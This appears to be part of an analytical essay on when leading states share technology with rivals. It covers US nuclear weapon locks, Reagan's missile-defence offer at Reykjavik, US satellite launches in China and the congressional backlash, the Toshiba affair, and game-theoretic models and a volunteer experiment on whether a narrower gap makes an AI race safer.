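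China was further behind. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China was a latecomer and eager to learn, while the United States led in every part of the field. In the mid-1990s the two countries' laboratories began working together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The work stopped at the end of the decade, when Washington accused China of stealing warhead designs, and the United States did not give China its advanced locks. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official contacts, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

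Pakistan became an American partner after the attacks of September 2001, and the United States had good reason to want Pakistan's nuclear weapons kept from terrorists. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, detectors and training for Pakistan, but had not supplied American weapon locks. US government lawyers thought that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might forbid supplying them, because the treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks would contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

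Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a method's complexity from that of the politics around it. In the 1990s Russia was both friendlier than China and better acquainted with American scientists, and the law was an obstacle only with Pakistan. Still, friendliness alone explains the cases poorly. The United States described its locks for Moscow's benefit within weeks of nearly going to war with the Soviet Union, but withheld them from Pakistan when Pakistan was a partner. Ding's distinction explains that contrast, since Moscow needed only an idea, while by 2001 a useful lock meant letting foreigners near the bomb.

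### The offer at Reykjavik

In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for stopping ballistic missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had limited each side to a small ground-based defence, on the theory that neither would strike first if it could not stop the other's retaliation. A larger defence could weaken that deterrent. Gorbachev suspected that SDI would let the United States strike first, and when Reagan offered to share it at their Geneva meeting in 1985, he did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

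Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons and to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In return he wanted both sides to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to keep SDI research inside laboratories.

Reagan read out his answer on the first afternoon. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record, shows that he offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share "the benefits of strategic defense" as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also addressed two Soviet fears. He said the shield was not meant for striking targets on the ground, because missiles already did that faster and better, and that nobody could use it to cover a first strike if no ballistic missiles were left.

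According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev replied at the end of the session that he was sorry but could not take the President seriously about sharing, since the United States was unwilling to give the Soviets "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories". He said that handing over the products of high technology would be a second American Revolution, and that it would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

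The United States did restrict exports of oil equipment, though the complaint about milk factories may have been rhetorical. President Carter had put such exports under special controls in 1978, and in 1982 Reagan had tried to stop even European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology.

The next morning, Reagan again offered to share the technology, this time proposing a binding treaty to share any research that showed promise for defence, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session. He said the United States would do this "out of our own self-interest", because the technology would not threaten anyone if everyone had it. Gorbachev still insisted that testing be confined to the laboratory for ten years.

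In the last session at Reykjavik, the Americans offered a text that accepted Gorbachev's ten-year term. According to the Soviet record in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, neither side would leave the ABM Treaty during that time, but both could continue the "research, development, and testing" it permitted. Gorbachev wanted the word "laboratory" added to limit this work, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, later argued that the limit would have done little harm to research at such an early stage.

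The two governments' records are good evidence of what the leaders said. The National Security Archive (2006) compared them and found differences of wording and detail but no direct contradictions. Gorbachev also repeated his reply on Soviet television on 14 October, saying that the Americans did not even want to share equipment for dairy plants, according to an American summary in the Reagan Library (1986).

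### Why Gorbachev could not rely on the promise

Reagan probably meant his offer, but Gorbachev had to consider what an American government would do once it had a working shield. In some areas of missile defence the Soviet Union was not behind, since it had a working system around Moscow and the United States had none. But SDI depended on computers, sensors and lasers, where the United States was ahead and spending heavily. Gorbachev said that the Americans had money and could do things the Soviets could not. Reagan told him that research was going so well that it would not need ten years.

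A promise to share later becomes harder to believe as the lead widens, because the temptation to break it grows. Suppose that the United States would lose 0.20 of the future if it broke the promise, through lost trust and a new arms race. Suppose also that being the only state with a shield is worth 0.04 for every year that the Soviet Union is behind. The United States would then keep its word as long as the lead was under five years.

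| Lead when the promise is made | Change each year | Lead after ten years | Gain from keeping the shield to itself | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Grows by half a year | 8 years | 0.32 | No |
| 3 years | None | 3 years | 0.12 | Yes |
| 3 years | Shrinks by a fifth of a year | 1 year | 0.04 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, and all three leaders would keep the promise if it came due on the day they made it. Reagan's optimism about the research was therefore a poor way to reassure the Soviet Union. A leader that expects its rival to catch up can make the same promise more convincingly.

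The timing also made the offer riskier for the Soviet Union, which would have dismantled its missiles over the same ten years in which the Americans were developing the shield. By the time the Americans were due to share it, the Soviet Union would have had few missiles left with which to punish a broken promise. Reagan reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to give up its atomic weapons after the Second World War, when it alone had them. This was unlikely to help, because that offer, the Baruch Plan, had also asked the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection before the Americans gave up anything.

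Reagan's best argument for sharing missile defence was that it served American interests. If only one side had a shield, the other might, out of fear, build more warheads or plan to fire early in a crisis. Sharing the shield would remove this hazard for both. But the argument depends on the Soviet Union still having missiles, and Reagan's plan would have eliminated them.

A treaty also could not easily define what the United States was promising, because the missile shield did not exist. Reagan spoke at different times of sharing the benefits, sharing the research and wanting everyone to have the shield. Sharing the benefits might mean only that an American system would protect Soviet territory, and the Americans could switch it off. Sharing the research would give the Soviets the know-how permanently, but it would also show them how to get past the American shield, which would give a later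 president a reason to refuse.

The promise would certainly have been left for a later president to keep. Reagan had just over two years left in office, and he told Gorbachev that the madman he wanted to guard against would appear in someone else's time. Not all of his own officials supported him. On 20 October the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* ran an article headlined "Reagan 'Corrected' by Poindexter on SDI Sharing", which appears in a list of translated Soviet articles at DTIC, the Pentagon's technical library. John Poindexter was Reagan's national security adviser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces.

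During the overnight talks between the delegations, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov said that the American position, which combined missile cuts with continued SDI testing, required "an exceptional level of trust". The offer to share missile defence was supposed to create some of that trust.

Gorbachev had reasons to refuse besides disbelief. His scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat a shield cheaply, and he said that the Soviet Union would not build one. In Time's *An Interview with Mikhail Gorbachev* he called a complete shield "sheer fantasy" but thought a limited one very dangerous, because it would speed up the arms race. He wanted nobody to develop the technology, so he had little use for a share of it.

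The National Security Archive asks what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the American offer to share missile defence. The Americans would have been under pressure to deliver, against fierce opposition from their own military. Gorbachev might also have made each year's missile cuts conditional on receiving that year's research results, so that if the Americans broke their promise, he would have lost only one year's missiles. This would have worked for most of the decade, but not at the end, when he would have had no more missiles to hold back.

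### What made the lock easy to share

The table compares the two offers to Moscow with the more advanced help that the United States gave Russia and mostly withheld from China and Pakistan.

| Offer | What the giver gains if the receiver has it | Use in an attack | How the receiver can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of a coded lock, 1962 | Less danger of an unauthorised launch | Almost none | Build a lock and test it |
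| Advanced warhead security, from the 1990s | The same, and less danger of theft | Little, but the work can expose weapon designs | Joint work over years, or trust in the supplier |
| Missile shield, 1986 | A rival with less fear of a first strike | Large, because it can block retaliation | Impossible until the system exists |

An offer is more believable when it also benefits the giver. Moscow could see why the United States would want Soviet weapons under firm control. But Pakistan's case shows that a common interest is not enough when the receiver cannot tell what else is inside the device. The most important advantage of the 1962 offer was probably that the Soviet Union could check it at once. It received the whole idea for free in one speech and could judge it by its own tests, so the offer involved no promise about the future.

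When a shared technology has little use in attack, that protects the giver more than the receiver. If the locks had made Soviet missiles more accurate, the United States would have had to weigh that against the reduced danger of an unauthorised launch, and by the arithmetic above, a small gain in accuracy would have been enough to outweigh it. A missile shield is a defence, but a state that has both a shield and missiles can threaten others more safely, so Reagan could offer to share it only together with the end of ballistic missiles. The most ambitious disarmament plan of the Cold War therefore had to come before the first delivery.

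Gorbachev's complaint suggested an easier test, which neither leader pursued. The United States could have sold the oil equipment that autumn, and the Soviet Union could have checked it on arrival. The sale would have proved little about missile defence, but it would have been some evidence that the United States was willing to let the Soviet Union have a useful technology.

Gorbachev was the first to compromise on testing, and by 30 October the Soviet leadership was prepared to accept SDI tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space. In 1987 he stopped making an agreement on medium-range missiles conditional on SDI, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles of that class, with each country's inspectors at the other's sites. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, so no later president had to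 decide whether to share it.

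## Satellite launches in China and the reaction in Congress, 1988 to 1999

In September 1988 the Reagan administration told Congress that it would let Chinese rockets launch three American-built satellites. This was a smaller decision about sharing than Reagan's offer of missile defence, but it lasted longer. The next two presidents, a Republican and a Democrat, kept the policy. In April 1998 a newspaper reported that American engineers had helped China fix its rockets, and within two months the House of Representatives voted by a large majority to end satellite exports to China.

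### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics*, by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), offers a way to think about such reversals. It describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, officials, firms and voters at another. A deal has to be acceptable at both tables, because the people at home must ratify it. Ratification can mean a formal vote or any other support the deal needs, such as a trade union's willingness to go along with it.

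Putnam called the set of deals that could win ratification at home a "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose a leader could transfer anything from 0 to 100 units of a technology, the laggard's public would accept no fewer than 30, and the leader's legislature would allow no more than 50. Any deal between 30 and 50 is possible. If a scandal lowers the legislature's limit to 35, the leader's negotiators can use this to get a better deal, because the laggard can now get at most 35. If it lowers the limit to 20, no deal is possible, even if the leader's government still thinks 40 would be best for the country.

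Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks a promise because it cannot get it ratified. Unlike a government in the commitment problem, this one wants to keep its word. The foreign partner loses either way and may not be able to tell the two cases apart, because a government that wants to break a promise can blame its legislature.

Publicity usually makes a deal harder to ratify, because it brings in people who lose little if there is no deal. Putnam thought this affected the United States more than most countries. Its economy is largely self-sufficient, so most citizens can do without any particular agreement, and its separation of powers gives Congress many chances to block one. This helps American negotiators bargain but makes other countries warier of dealing with them.

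Divisions at home can also help a deal. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt let other governments push him into a spending programme that he privately wanted. But this requires a faction at home that favours what the foreigners want. Putnam noted that in arms talks nobody criticises a negotiator for getting too many concessions from the other side. Sharing technology with a rival is similar, except that the firms selling it have a reason to support the deal.

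### Cheap launches and failed rockets

The satellite policy was meant to give China launch business without giving it American technology. *China*, a chronology by the Congressional Research Service, lists the conditions. In December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement to protect American technology at the launch sites. In January 1989 they agreed that China could launch nine American-built satellites by the end of 1994, at prices in line with Western ones.

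China's Long March rockets came from the same designs as its long-range nuclear missiles. The CIA compared space rockets and missiles in eleven categories of technology and found that six were the same, four were similar, and only one, the warhead, was unique to missiles. Any help with the rockets could therefore help the missiles too.

The launches also gave Washington something to withhold. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China but let the president waive the ban in the national interest. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton issued thirteen waivers. Washington also imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 because China had sent missile technology to Pakistan, and lifted them after China promised to limit its missile exports. American satellite makers lobbied hard against the 1993 sanctions. The chairman of Martin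 Marietta complained that the sanctions made American companies look like "an unreliable supplier".

The technology leaked after failed launches. A Chinese rocket destroyed an Australian satellite built by the American company Hughes in 1992, and another destroyed a second Hughes satellite in January 1995. In February 1996 a new model of rocket tipped over as it left the pad and crashed near a village, destroying a satellite built by Loral, another American company. China reported six deaths, but other accounts put the number at about a hundred.

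Hughes concluded that in 1995 strong winds had crushed the fairing, the cover that protects the satellite. The company showed Chinese engineers what was wrong with their calculations of the forces on the rocket. A single licensing officer at the Commerce Department cleared Hughes's report for release to China without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

After the 1996 crash, insurers demanded an outside review. China's state launch company asked Wah Lim, a senior Loral engineer, to lead one, and Hughes engineers joined it. The Chinese had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. Lim's committee thought this did not explain the flight data and suggested two other places to look. The Chinese then ran more tests, dropped their first explanation and found the fault in one of those places. A Loral engineer had faxed the committee's draft report to Beijing without an export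 licence.

Loral said in 1998 that its engineers had only reviewed a Chinese investigation and had passed on no significant technology. That claim is hard to reconcile with the change in the Chinese explanation. Finding the cause of a failure depends largely on tacit know-how. In both investigations, American specialists spent days working through the evidence with Chinese specialists, and the Bucy task force had ranked this kind of prolonged contact highest among ways of transferring technology.

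### How Congress reversed the policy

By the time the story broke, President Clinton had made two decisions that were easy to attack. In March 1996 he overruled his secretary of state and moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to exporters. In February 1998 he issued a waiver for another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, although the Justice Department had warned that this could damage its criminal investigation of Loral. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. The head of a Justice Department task force later concluded that the case against Schwartz probably did not merit investigation.

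According to CRS, a secret White House memo of 12 March 1998 proposed letting China launch more satellites, under a single blanket waiver, if it did more to stop the spread of missiles. The *Washington Times* published the memo on 23 March, and in April the *New York Times* reported the investigation of Loral and Hughes.

On 20 May 1998 the House voted 417 to 4 against new space or missile agreements with China, and 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to it. The ban did not survive negotiations with the Senate. The final law moved satellites back to the State Department's munitions list, alongside weapons, from March 1999. It also required a licence for any help in investigating a failed launch. Clinton said he "strongly opposed" the move, but he signed the law in October because the change was part of the annual defence bill.

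The munitions-list law came before the Cox Report, the best-known document of the affair. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, finished the classified report in January 1999 and released a public version in May. The report found that China had made a "serious, sustained" effort over twenty years to obtain American technology. It also found that Hughes and Loral had knowingly acted without the required licences, and that their advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could do the same for future missiles. Its most sensational charge was that China had stolen the designs of American nuclear warheads.

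All nine members of the Cox Committee, four of them Democrats, had approved the committee's report. But Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report* describes a "firestorm of criticism" after the release, and one of those Democrats, John Spratt, issued a highly critical statement the same day. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, called the committee's language inflammatory and argued that it exaggerated how much American technology had sped up the development of a new Chinese missile. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the committee listed losses without weighing them against the benefits of working with China.

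Much of this criticism concerned the nuclear charges, and there was less disagreement about the rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that China had used American technology in the missiles it had already deployed, and thought that help from other countries had probably mattered more. It still concluded that the information would help China improve its missiles. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said that any transfers had improved China's missiles "only incrementally". The Hughes advice concerned reliability, not range or accuracy, and the missiles China had deployed did not use fairings.

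Loral settled the government's charges for $20 million in 2002 without admitting to them, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. The violations were real, but the military harm was probably modest. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. Some people took this as proof of American help, but China's engineers would also have learned from their own failures.

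### What the stricter rules cost

The munitions list covered sales to friendly countries as well as to China. Breaking Defense reports that the American share of the world's space business fell from about 70 per cent to less than 30 per cent by 2008, and that an industry association estimated that satellite makers lost $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. According to CSIS, a Washington research centre, space companies reported in a government survey that licensing problems lost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That is about $0.6 billion a year, compared with roughly $2 billion a year in the industry's estimate. The survey could have missed customers who never asked an American company for a price, and the industry had a reason to blame the rules for every lost sale.

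Falling demand explains part of the decline. Commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. However, The Space Review found that the slump hit American manufacturers harder than others. The French company Alcatel offered a satellite without any American parts that needed a licence, and its market share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. In 2005 a Long March rocket launched one of these satellites. The State Department disputed that the satellites were free of controlled parts, and Alcatel's successor dropped the line in 2013. Britain's ban on exporting machines may have helped Belgian machine makers in the same way.

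Congress and the administration took about fifteen years to undo the rules for friendly countries. A 2012 report by the Defense and State Departments concluded that most communications satellites could safely be taken off the munitions list, according to Law360 (2012), but recommended keeping the ban on exports to China, as LexBlog notes. SatNews' *ITAR Regulatory Environment Has Been Altered* (2014) describes the new rules that moved the satellites off the list.

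### The Toshiba affair

Congress had reacted similarly in 1987, although in that case no government had chosen to share technology. In January the National Academies panel on export controls estimated that the controls cost the United States 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year. Multinational Monitor (1987) reports that within months Congress learned that subsidiaries of two companies in allied countries had broken those controls. Toshiba Machine of Japan had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for shaping submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway had supplied the computers that guided them. The better propellers made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to detect.

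The companies had lied to their own governments. King's College London notes that Kongsberg told Norwegian officials its equipment was for less sophisticated machines. Tech Monitor puts the whole contract at less than $18 million, far below the panel's estimate of $9 billion a year. But that estimate was spread across the whole economy, while the propellers were a specific danger to American sailors.

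In late June the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba, which owned just over half of Toshiba Machine. Japan's trade minister flew to Washington to plead for restraint and found the atmosphere "extremely severe", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Reagan administration argued that sanctions would do more harm than good and that it should work with allies to improve the controls. Its position became harder to defend in August, when the CIA briefed officials on strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba itself had sent microelectronic technology to eastern Europe (CIA, *The Toshiba Case*).

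American companies that did business with Toshiba also lobbied against the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987) reported that Congress was reconsidering because the ban could cost these companies so much. In 1988 Congress settled for milder penalties, which banned imports from the subsidiary for three years and barred the government from buying from the parent.

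### Why one transfer can outweigh years of gains

The satellite policy had real benefits, but most voters would not have noticed them. A few companies got more orders, their customers got cheaper launches, and Washington gained some influence over Chinese missile sales. Opponents could point to a rocket that had crashed near a village, a fax to Beijing and a party donor. The State Department later added that Hughes had hired a Chinese general's son as an interpreter without mentioning his father, who was responsible for missiles and satellites.

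Putnam expected groups with a concentrated interest in a deal to have special influence over its ratification. The satellite makers had this influence while few people were paying attention, and it helped them get the 1993 sanctions relaxed and licensing moved to the Commerce Department. After April 1998, the same lobbying looked like evidence of corruption. American companies had more success in the Toshiba affair, perhaps because they were defending their own supplies rather than sales to a rival.

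An official who approves a harmful export may have to explain it to a congressional committee, but will rarely hear again about a harmless export they refused. Refusal is therefore safer for the official, even when most approvals would benefit the country.

A foreign partner can anticipate all this. Suppose a lagging state must give up 10 to join a sharing arrangement, for instance by closing a programme of its own, and gains 2 for each year the arrangement lasts. Its expected gain depends on the chance that the leader's politics will end the arrangement in any given year.

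| Chance of ending each year | Average length | Laggard's total gain | Worth spending 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 20 | Yes |
| 20% | 5 years | 10 | Break-even |
| 33% | 3 years | 6 | No |

The United States suspended satellite exports to China in 1990, 1991 and 1993, and tightened the rules again in 1999. Presidents soon waived the suspensions, and China's own missile sales caused two of them, so the average of about one restriction every three years overstates the risk of a cutoff. The 1999 tightening, however, lasted. China had signed a $200 million contract for Chinasat-8 in 1997, but in January 2001 the State Department returned Loral's export application without acting on it. China launched no commercial satellites in 2001 or 2002.

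A laggard that expects such treatment will keep its own programme going, as China did with its satellites, or ask for the most valuable items first. Both responses make the arrangement less attractive to the leader. Threatening to end the arrangement gives the leader little influence over a laggard with its own programme, and the leader cannot take back know-how it has already shared.

A leading state could reduce the risk by getting its legislature's agreement at the start. Putnam describes how the United States did this for trade after Congress refused to carry out part of an earlier agreement. A 1974 law guaranteed that Congress would vote on each trade deal as a whole, without amendments, and set up committees through which industries could advise the negotiators. The satellite policy relied on presidential waivers instead, so few members of Congress had any stake in defending it. The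 wartime promises to share atomic secrets with Britain had the same weakness, since Congress passed the McMahon Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. But a vote in advance is hardest to win when the partner is a rival, and a later Congress can still repeal the agreement.

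## Models and experiments on whether a narrower gap makes a race safer

The break-even rule takes the chance of a shared disaster as given, and its invented example assumes that sharing cuts that chance from 30 per cent to 5. A real leader would have to work out how both states will behave once the gap has shrunk, since either might take more risks or fewer. Stafford and Trager's model of technology traded for restraint does not answer this question, because under its deal the gap never changes and only the leader does research. Since 2013, researchers worried about artificial intelligence (AI) have built models of the problem, and since 2024 experimenters have tested how paid volunteers, and then AI systems, behave in a simple race.

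### A close race in which the leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is enmity and ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

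Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level at least Δ lower, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. The table shows the results when e is 0.8.

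| Gap | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The laggard never wins, but when it is close behind, the leader has to cut corners to stay ahead, which makes the race dangerous. A leader with a gap of 1.2 could share technology until the gap was 0.8 without any loss of safety. Each transfer after that raises the danger. Even the laggard would be better off refusing help that left it only slightly behind.

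That last result is odd, and it comes from the assumptions. The highest-scoring team is certain to win, however small its lead. Only the winner's precautions matter, so a losing team's accident during the race harms nobody. Each team also chooses once and cannot wait until it understands the technology better.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, which matters if sharing brings in a new competitor. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety.

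### A laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the laggard can advance by luck and either state can wait to deploy. Knowledge of the technology has three levels, and in each period a state has a fixed chance of moving up one. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the top level can deploy safely and win. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

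A laggard on the bottom level has only one version, which it barely understands. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, while deploying now gives it a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Waiting is worth −e. Deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7e, because there is a 70 per cent chance that it neither wins nor causes a disaster, and so still loses. It therefore deploys if e is more than a third. If its chance of winning is only 5 per cent, it deploys only if e is more than two thirds.

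If the same laggard catches up, it can get the same performance with much less risk and has as good a chance as its rival of reaching the top level first, so it has less reason to gamble. Whether the race as a whole becomes safer depends on what the laggard was doing before.

| Rivalry | Laggard while it is behind | Both states once level | Danger when the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Waits | Wait until the technology is safe | Stays at zero |
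| Moderate, or bitter with a weak laggard | Waits | Deploy the weaker version | Rises |
| Bitter, with a fairly capable laggard | Gambles | Deploy the weaker version, which both now understand better | Falls |

The full text is a draft marked preliminary, though GovAI's public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives the same main findings.

This is the best argument in these models for sharing with a bitter rival, but it applies only if the leader shares enough. A bitter rival with crude technology does little harm, because it has no real chance of winning. Help that makes it capable but still leaves it behind leads it to take dangerous risks. Stafford and colleagues expect such a laggard to grow more reckless as it starts to catch up. A small transfer to a bitter rival could therefore be more dangerous than either a large one or none. This is a problem for trade in stages, which protects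 the leader against broken promises by moving slowly.

Stafford and colleagues discuss whether other countries should help the laggard catch up or help the leader pull further away, since either could end the gambling. They prefer to reduce enmity, because in their model more enmity never makes a race safer. This caution seems right, because nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1 or know in advance how well a rival's crude technology will work, and a leader could easily misjudge which kind of race it is in. Stafford and colleagues also compare a tie with a one-step gap, and they look at the safest outcome where several are possible.

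The two models disagree about a narrow gap because they differ on who cuts corners. In Armstrong's model, the leader does so under pressure from behind. In Stafford's, it is mostly the laggard, although the leader may also hurry to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In two models from 2026, the laggard can also keep racing when the leader would pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has one equilibrium in which the leader pauses at a chosen distance beyond what is safe while the laggard races to catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows a catastrophe to be worse than defeat, and for some combinations of the gap and the severity of the catastrophe, the leader prefers to pause while the laggard still races.

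### Safer technology that states use more

Sharing safety methods can lower the risk of accidents without helping the laggard to win, but it may not avoid the problem, because people who feel safer often take more risks. This effect is called risk compensation. For example, a state might refuse to deploy a powerful weapon that has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, but deploy it once the chance falls to one in six.

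Stafford and colleagues give an example with an enmity of 0.3 and a leader one level ahead. The weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version has a chance above about 20 per cent, both states wait and deploy the weaker version only if the laggard draws level. In the model, about 4 per cent of such races end in disaster. If safety research cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 21 per cent to 16, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and about 17 per cent of races end in disaster. Further research lowers that share, but even if it cut the risk to 5 per cent, slightly more races would end in disaster than before the research began.

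Risk compensation matters less between bitter rivals. They are more willing to deploy their most dangerous technology whatever the risk, so making it safer is more likely to be a clear gain. Sharing a safety method can therefore do more good when the recipient is an enemy than when it is a moderate rival. The coded lock that the United States described in 1962 is an example, because the Soviet Union had already deployed the weapons that the locks would protect.

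Stafford and colleagues suggest that with moderate rivals, it may be better to hold back partial improvements until they add up to a large reduction in risk. Another option is to make a less powerful version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it instead. Both options depend on knowing how close a rival is to deploying, which is often secret.

### Knowing how large the gap is

A leader that shares technology usually reveals something about how far ahead it is, and a laggard that accepts inspectors reveals how far behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues found that such information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and each has a capability between 0 and 2. By their formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

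When teams' capabilities are secret, a strong team can be careful because it probably has the lead. Only a weak team cuts corners, so a reckless team wins only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams cut corners if they are closely matched.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that whether a narrower gap makes a race safer depends on how much a small lead matters. In their model of two states, the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−mx)), where x is its lead in score and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 60 per cent of the time if m is 2 and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's, in which the state with the higher score always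 wins.

In simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than secrecy when m was above about 6, and safer when m was lower. Close rivals have the most to gain from cutting corners when a small lead decides the race, so they quickly become careful when a small lead does not decide it. Under secrecy, a weak state keeps cutting corners for longer because it must assume its rival is stronger. Public information lets it see that it is hopelessly behind and give up.

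A leader that wants a safer race should therefore be more open early, when research is uncertain and luck matters, than near the end, when the remaining steps are clear. Research on the atomic bomb went through both stages. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing fission research. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American project was large and secret. Luck probably mattered less by then, but the stakes of the war had also risen, which would explain the secrecy just as well.

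Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the rest of their argument with other Cold War races. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about how fast Soviet factories were producing long-range missiles, hoping that the Americans would give up. He offered no proof, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, so the United States sped up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An honest count would have shown the Americans that they were ahead and might have slowed them down. In the satellite race, accurate information sped the Americans up. Everyone could see Sputnik, and the Americans knew they were close behind, so they hurried to launch their own satellite within four months.

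These cases show how the model might apply, but they are too few and too hand-picked to test it. Missile counts also measure effort, not skipped safety precautions. Another example, South Africa's secret bomb programme, is meant to illustrate a small gap with a capable leader, although South Africa was decades behind both superpowers.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This makes the race more dangerous at every level of information. A leader worried about accidents in a rival's laboratories therefore has more reason to share safety methods than Armstrong's model implies, unless risk compensation cancels the gain.

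### A race between volunteers

All these models assume that states calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

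The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Choosing Unsafe was tempting. A player who chose it once in nine rounds, against a rival who always chose Safe, would win the whole prize with a setback risk of less than 7 per cent, even if the maximum risk was 60 per cent. Players chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in about 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

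Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Players were no more careful at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60, and a separate test of their taste for gambling did not predict how they played. The finding in the title came from later exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns the researchers had not committed to testing. Such patterns are more likely to be due to chance.

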